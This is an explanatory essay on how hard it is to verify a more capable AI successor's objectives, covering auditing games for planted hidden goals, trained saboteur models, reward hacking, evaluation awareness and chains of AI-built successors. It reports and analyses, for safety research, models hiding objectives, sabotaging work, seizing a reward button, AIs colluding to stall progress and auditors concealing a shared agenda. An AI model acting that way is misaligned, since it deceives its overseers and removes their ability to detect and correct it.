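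A nearly correct description of the objective may not be good enough either, because a capable system can find the cases where the stated goal differs from the intended one. One remedy is *quantilization*, in which a system picks at random from the best-looking actions instead of taking the best one. Suppose the system overrates the actions a person might normally take by 1 point on average. If it picks at random from the top 1 per cent of those actions, it will overrate its choice by at most 100 points on average, because at worst all the error is in that top 1 per cent. There is no such limit for a system that always takes the single best-looking action. However, Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a system that quantilizes to build successors that do the same.

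### Whether there is one objective to know

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody needs to predict every move of the Go program AlphaGo to know that it will play towards a win. They deny that this helps with safety, because they think nobody can know a general AI's *utility function*, the measure of how much it wants each outcome, without first predicting its behaviour. They consider three views of what a utility function is:

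- **A summary of behaviour.** Rabbits desire carrots in the sense that they tend to eat them. To know that an AI doesn't want to hurt people, we would already have to know that it tends not to.
- **Something learned in training.** The builder has to find out what the system learned, which again seems to require predicting what it will do.
- **Something engineers write into the system.** Knowing it would solve the problem, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a fantasy for the kinds of AI likely to become generally intelligent.

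They call the appeal to utility functions circular on the first two views, which is too strong for summaries of behaviour. Someone who has watched rabbits eat carrots in a hundred gardens can reasonably expect it in the next one. The weakness of this ordinary induction is that it may fail in unfamiliar situations, which a very capable successor is likely to meet. For learned goals, the appeal is not circular if a builder can discover the goal in some other way, for example from the training data or the network's internal activity. Whether anyone can do this is a question for experiments.

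More basically, a system may have more than one objective. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent trying to save the world that creates a sub-agent only to make money. The sub-agent might propose plans that look merely profitable but would destroy the world. Training can also produce sub-agents by accident, since a search for programs that perform well may find programs that pursue their own goals.

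An objective can also depend on context. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic. The models committed almost no blatant sabotage on general coding tasks unrelated to the company. Someone who tested them only on such tasks would probably have concluded that their objective was to be helpful. A correct description of their objective would have to include the exception for work at Anthropic, and the objective of a system with thousands of such exceptions might not be much simpler than its behaviour.

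### What the good regulator theorem requires

If Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum were right about the good regulator theorem, knowing an AI's objective would not be enough to control it. The theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970).

In the theorem, a system is in some state S, a regulator gives a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Regulation is successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its *entropy*:

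H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

The theorem is that the simplest successful regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

For example, suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot. A thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees in mild and hot weather. In cold weather it turns on the heating at random half the time, and the room is at 20 degrees with heating and 10 degrees without. The room is therefore at 20 degrees five-sixths of the time, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the thermostat always heats the room in cold weather, the entropy is 0. The general proof similarly shows that if a regulator's random choice in some state can lead to two different outcomes, always choosing the outcome that is already more likely overall lowers the entropy. Any remaining random choices don't affect the outcome, and Conant and Ashby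 exclude them as unnecessary complexity.

This is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The function h can be anything, and *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* notes that it may even give the same response in every state, which nobody would normally call a model. The theorem also measures good regulation by low entropy in the outcome, and a thermostat that reliably heated a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit would achieve very low entropy.

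Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives conditions under which a regulator really does need a model. The regulator first receives some data about the system and has to store a summary of it. Only later does it learn which problem it has to solve. There are three further requirements:

- The regulator always makes the best decision it can.
- It stores as little information as possible.
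- The possible problems are varied enough that, for any two different sets of beliefs about the system, at least one problem has a different best decision.

Under these conditions, the summary has to be equivalent to the probabilities that the data support for each state of the system. The regulator has to store any difference between two sets of data that changes these probabilities, because some problem will depend on it. Storing other differences would be a waste, since data that support the same probabilities lead to the same decisions.

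A verifier who only has to decide whether to switch on a successor may need to store no more than a yes or a no, just as a doctor who will only have to say whether a patient is allergic to penicillin can forget the rest of the patient's notes. Getting that answer could still take an enormous amount of work, which the theorem doesn't measure. Someone who has to counter whatever the successor does next is more like a doctor who might have to answer any question about the patient's condition, and so needs to remember everything relevant in the notes. The objection has more force against that kind of control.

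Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that applies to every good regulator, but with a looser idea of a model. An observer decides which states of the regulator and its environment count as good. If the two start in some set of good states and never leave it, the observer can consistently treat each state of the regulator as a belief about the environment. Even a doorstop has a model in this sense. It has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is in an acceptable position never changes.

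Virgo and colleagues also raise a difficulty with reading an objective from a machine: in their theory the observer supplies the goal, and another observer could attribute a different one to the same machine. They add that these interpretations are not arbitrary, because they depend on real patterns in what the machine does. A builder could therefore find several objectives that all fit a successor's behaviour so far but imply different behaviour in future.

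### Searching for planted objectives

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other people try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

Human teams can't play the same game twice, so researchers have replaced them with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model Marks and colleagues had trained, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single agent found the model's objective 13 per cent of the time, often because it stuck to an early guess. Running many agents and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. Access to the training data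 and the model's internals was essential. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may overstate how well it works.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained all 56 not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right. The table shows its success rate with different tools.

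| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text | Control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages | Control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Supply the first words of the model's reply | Control of the reply | 51.6% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |

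The three best tools used a second model to generate many varied prompts. Without those prompts, they were no better than chat alone. Pushing models towards honesty made the results worse, partly because the models then reported faults they didn't have.

Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. Tools that used a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the same tools did worse than chat alone. The hardest group combined example conversations with the stronger training; its average success rate was 22.2 per cent, and no tool helped much.

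The investigator often had the evidence but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. The investigator saw internal signs related to competitive programming problems, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for this kind of cheating. As with problems in NP, checking the right hypothesis was much easier than finding it. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger one would probably do better.

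People can still add a lot to an automated audit. Treutlein and colleagues gave a researcher two hours to sort their three saboteurs from two harmless models. An automated agent had already produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. The researcher read the conversations the agent had scored as most worrying and classified all five models correctly, without looking inside them. The agent flagged only one of the saboteurs in its own summary, because the evidence about the others got lost among thousands of conversations. But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and some stated their intentions outright.

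Methods for reading a model's internals have improved since then. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that uses two copies of the model under study. One describes a piece of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The technology site Noqta (2026) reports that agents with this tool identified a model's hidden motives in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with under 3 per cent for other methods. According to Anthropic, agents with the tool could succeed even without the model's training data.

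The descriptions that natural language autoencoders produce can be false, because training mainly rewards accurate reconstruction. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that training for too long can make the autoencoders worse at some kinds of audit.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports the most successful result so far. Researchers planted objectives in language models, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then compared each model's internal activity with that of a panel of other models and looked for features that the panel could not account for. The feature that matched the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, they ranked the features by comparing conversations that showed the objective with conversations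 that didn't. A builder who doesn't know the objective would not know which conversations to compare.

Researchers planted all these objectives with a small amount of extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that find planted behaviours will also find natural ones.

Finding nothing is also weak evidence that a successor has no hidden objective. Suppose a builder puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10 per cent and runs a search that never raises false alarms. If the search would detect such an objective 58 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. With a 22 per cent detection rate, the chance only falls to about 8 per cent.

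### A chess computer and a reward button

To enter Deep Blue in a match against Kasparov, its programmers needed to know only that its objective was to win and that it was good at chess. The rules of chess define winning exactly, and the machine could act only by making legal moves. Its programmers were happy for it to win by any sequence of legal moves, so they had no reason to care which one it played.

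The same kind of knowledge can mislead when a system has more ways to act. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an AI whose programmers press a button whenever it does something they like. Suppose an audit correctly finds that the AI's objective is to have the button pressed as often as possible. The programmers might conclude that it aims to please them, and its behaviour so far would support this.

Suppose the programmers press the AI's button 50 times a day for good work. If the AI seized the button, it could press it once a second, or 86,400 times a day. If it tried and failed, the programmers would shut it down. Trying to seize the button is the better choice if the chance of success is more than 50 in 86,400, or 1 in 1,728. An AI with a 1 in 10,000 chance would keep doing good work, but a more capable successor with the same objective and a 1 in 100 chance would try to take the button. To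 predict this, the programmers would need to know what the successor could do as well as what it wanted.

They could also change the objective. Demski and Garrabrant describe a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the AI judges each plan's expected results by its current standards, instead of trying to receive a high score later. The AI would then gain nothing by seizing the button, unless its current standards favoured that. But someone still has to supply the standards. If the AI's goal is to satisfy human preferences, for example, it might give people a drug that makes them want nothing except more of the drug.

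## Whether these limits weigh less on an AI than on its human makers

The builder that has to check a successor may itself be an AI. By late 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of the company's code and helping to audit its new models. An AI may be better able than a person to judge what a successor is trying to achieve, but only if its advantages apply to the limits that make this judgment hard.

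Some limits apply equally to an AI and its human makers. Rice's theorem holds for a data centre as much as for a person with pencil and paper, and Gödel's second theorem applies to both a mathematician and an AI that rely on the same formal system. The Löbian obstacle may be worse for an AI, because an engineer could build one that acts only on proofs, and no person acts that way.

Other limits depend on speed, memory or access, and here an AI may have an advantage, though how much depends on the problem. Copies of an AI can divide up reading a network's weights, but an exhaustive search takes twice as long with each extra yes-or-no variable, so a verifier that is a million times faster can handle only about 20 more variables.

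### Salib's argument that an AI has the same problem

The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that aligning a more capable AI would be roughly as hard for another AI as for people. He writes of AIs having fears and reasons, but only as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act.

An AI seems to start with one big advantage over its human makers. Human values are complicated and hard to write down, but an AI trained to make paper clips could give its successor a copy of its *objective function*, the formula that scored it during training.

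This can go wrong if the formula counts only the clips that the AI itself makes. The successor would then gain nothing from its parent's clips, and the two would compete for the same steel. The parent could avoid this by having both share a single score.

More fundamentally, the parent may not care about the formula it was trained on. Suppose it made its clips by bending metal, and training taught it to value bending metal for its own sake. A more inventive successor, trained on the same formula, might discover that casting is faster and learn to value that instead. The successor would score higher on the formula, but the parent would consider the metal wasted.

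Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In one of Salib's examples, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, and opening each one used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training. When researchers moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them.

To pass on its real goals, the parent would have to find them among billions of parameters, as human researchers do. A complete copy of its own weights would contain those goals, but having the copy would not be enough for the parent to know what they are.

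An exact copy of the parent would have the same goals without anyone having to read them. Salib objects that learned goals probably refer to the AI that has them, because training rewards an AI for what it does itself. If the parent wants to maximise its own bending, its copy will want to maximise the copy's bending, and the two will compete. This objection is weaker, because it depends on what the AI happened to learn. An AI that wants patients to be healthy, whoever treats them, would not conflict with its copies over that goal. A parent could also pass on its standards by grading its successor's behaviour, much as people do when they train models. The successor might learn the wrong lesson from the grades, but the parent would be no worse off than a human trainer.

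Salib then considers three abilities that an AI could acquire in six different orders: improving itself, seeing the risk that an improved version would have different goals, and aligning the improved version.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
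| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is the most likely, because easier abilities usually come first. Most people can follow the argument that AI is risky, very few can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If alignment came before self-improvement, as in the last three rows, it would probably be the easier of the two. People can already improve AI, so in that case they should soon be able to align it too.

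Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time once AIs reached roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The AIs might agree among themselves to stop, perhaps by showing one another their code, and might sabotage human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs.

No such pause had appeared by late 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence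 METR found most informative.

This doesn't refute Salib outright. His prediction concerns AIs that can improve themselves, and METR (2026) thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. But Salib found that GPT-4 could explain the risk that a successor poses to an AI, and much more capable models now help build successors every day. An AI trained to follow instructions may not care enough about preserving its present goals to refuse to help.

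### What an AI verifier might do better

Human engineers and an AI can both read a successor's weights directly, so any advantage the AI has in doing this must come from reading them faster or understanding them better.

An AI might understand its successor better than humans could because it shares the successor's concepts. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests that interpreting an AI could be easier for another AI because the two might "think" in the same language. This is plausible for closely related models, and natural language autoencoders already use a copy of a model to describe that model's internal activity. The advantage would shrink if the successor developed better concepts than its parent had, just as a physician who believed in humours would struggle to follow a modern doctor's reasoning.

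A model can also judge its own work with little computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation for harmful requests straight after replying. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The assessments improve as the model does, because the same model makes them. But Claude was looking for misuse by users, and a model that reports this might not report its own bad intentions.

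Numbers and speed are clearer advantages. The essay's example is 10,000 copies of an excellent researcher working at ten times human speed. In a month they would do more than 8,000 years' worth of research. However, work in which each step depends on the one before would advance by only ten months' worth, and identical copies would tend to miss the same things.

### A chain of slightly stronger successors

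The essay mainly argues that no AI has to align a system vastly more capable than itself. People align the first AI, which aligns a slightly stronger one, and so on. Each AI in this chain needs only a trustworthy predecessor, unlike the supervisors in Gumbau Mezquita's regress, who each need a stronger supervisor.

The argument has the form of a proof by induction:

1. **Base case.** People can build an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months.
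2. **Induction step.** An AI that reliably follows instructions on tasks of a given length can build another that does so on tasks twice as long.

If both are true, ten steps lead from one-year tasks to tasks that would take a person about a thousand years.

Commenters on the essay objected that the base case assumes a solution to alignment. One pointed out that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. The essay requires only that the first AI follow instructions on tasks similar to those in its training, not that it be safe with unlimited power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would have to surpass the best human scientists, and would be too dangerous to trust until alignment was solved. The disagreement is partly about how clever that first AI must be.

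The induction step is no easier to establish. It requires that building a trustworthy 24-month AI be a 12-month task. If the task took 30 months and copies of the 12-month AI couldn't divide the work, the induction would fail at its first step. The essay suggests two ways for a weaker AI to train a stronger one. Many 12-month agents could jointly grade one 24-month agent, or a 12-month agent could set forecasting questions about past events and withhold the answers. The second method tests ability much better than it tests objectives.

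In practice, each step has some chance of failing. The table gives the chance that the last AI in the chain is trustworthy. The first two rows assume that failures are independent and permanent.

| Each step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% reliable | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% reliable | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99% reliable, with repairs | 95.7% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

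In the last row, whenever one generation is untrustworthy, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone repairs the fault in the next. The chance that the final AI is trustworthy levels off at about 95 per cent, however long the chain. But the chance that all 100 generations are trustworthy is still only 37 per cent. Repairs are therefore enough only if a bad generation can't do permanent damage before the repair. A bad generation might also resist repair, and if it always succeeded, the last row would be the same as the first.

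Correlated errors can raise or lower the chance that a chain of steps succeeds. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chain has about a 37 per cent chance of success. If every step instead uses the same method, which has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw and otherwise always works, the chance of success is 99 per cent.

Correlated errors do harm when several overseers are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. Suppose that each step has a 10 per cent chance of introducing a fault, and that three overseers each miss a tenth of faults and repair the rest. If their misses are independent, a fault remains in only one step in 10,000, and all 100 steps of a task succeed about 99 per cent of the time. If all three miss the same faults, a fault remains in one step in 100, and the success rate falls to about 37 per cent.

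An objective may also drift gradually over generations of successors. If each generation shifts it by one unit in a random direction along a line, it will typically be about 10 units from the original after 100 generations. If every shift is in the same direction, it will be 100 units away, even though each successor closely resembles its parent. Comparing successors with the original standard would help. For example, halving the total distance before each new shift would keep it below two units. The comparison works only while the original standard still makes sense in the successor's concepts.

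### Building and auditing models in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. Another instance of Claude checks every proposed change. Anthropic estimated that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck.

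Anthropic is unsure what would happen to alignment if models built their successors without human help. The models might find new solutions, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. Or the rare misalignment in today's models could compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood". The company wants to develop ways for labs to verify that others have slowed down or paused. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that in December 2025 OpenAI said recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

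The closest test of the induction step came in August 2026, when Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. On deception in a small model, Claude closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, while proposals from six human safety researchers closed an average of 20 per cent. The comparison is unfair to the humans because they could not test and revise their proposals.

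Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours it tried more than 50 methods and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This is good evidence that a weaker model can improve a stronger one's measured behaviour. It is much weaker evidence about its objectives, because people chose the problems in advance and a model with a hidden objective could score well on all of them. A monitor, itself a Claude model, also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts of Claude's research.

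Newer models haven't always behaved better. In July 2026 Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit. In September it found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5, though better than its own predecessor, Mythos 5. The differences are small, but a builder can't assume that trustworthiness will rise with capability.

The audits are also getting harder to interpret. In the audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the findings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts contained signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5 was 32 per cent. The auditors could detect this awareness, but cheema objects that Anthropic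 said little about how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

### Competent verifiers with their own agenda

A verifier may understand a successor perfectly and still give a false report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's own risk assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Mythos 5 searched internal messages, documents and code for 24 minutes before giving its verdict. It first disclosed its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It then said one section was more reassuring than the evidence justified, noted that test material had leaked into training data, and objected to the complete redaction of an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

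An honest reviewer would do this, but a dishonest one might also make a few fair criticisms to win trust. Anthropic takes this kind of danger seriously. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's list of ways a model could cause catastrophic harm includes undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and hiding weaknesses in code to help later misaligned models.

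Poor work by a capable model can be hard to notice. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that it had deliberately made Claude less effective at helping users develop frontier language models, and relays the complaint that those users would never know. The company imposed that limit, but a model that held back on its own could be just as hard to detect.

Anyone can check an auditor's example of bad behaviour by running the program, so the example is useful whatever the auditor's motives. If the auditor reports that it found none and offers no proof, the builder has to trust both its competence and its honesty. The builder can test the auditor by planting faults and counting how many it reports, but an auditor that recognises the test may be honest only during the test.

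If Salib is right, an auditor whose goals conflict with the successor's would have a reason to expose it. But the auditor most able to recognise the successor's hidden objective might be one that shares it, and such an auditor would have a reason not to report it.
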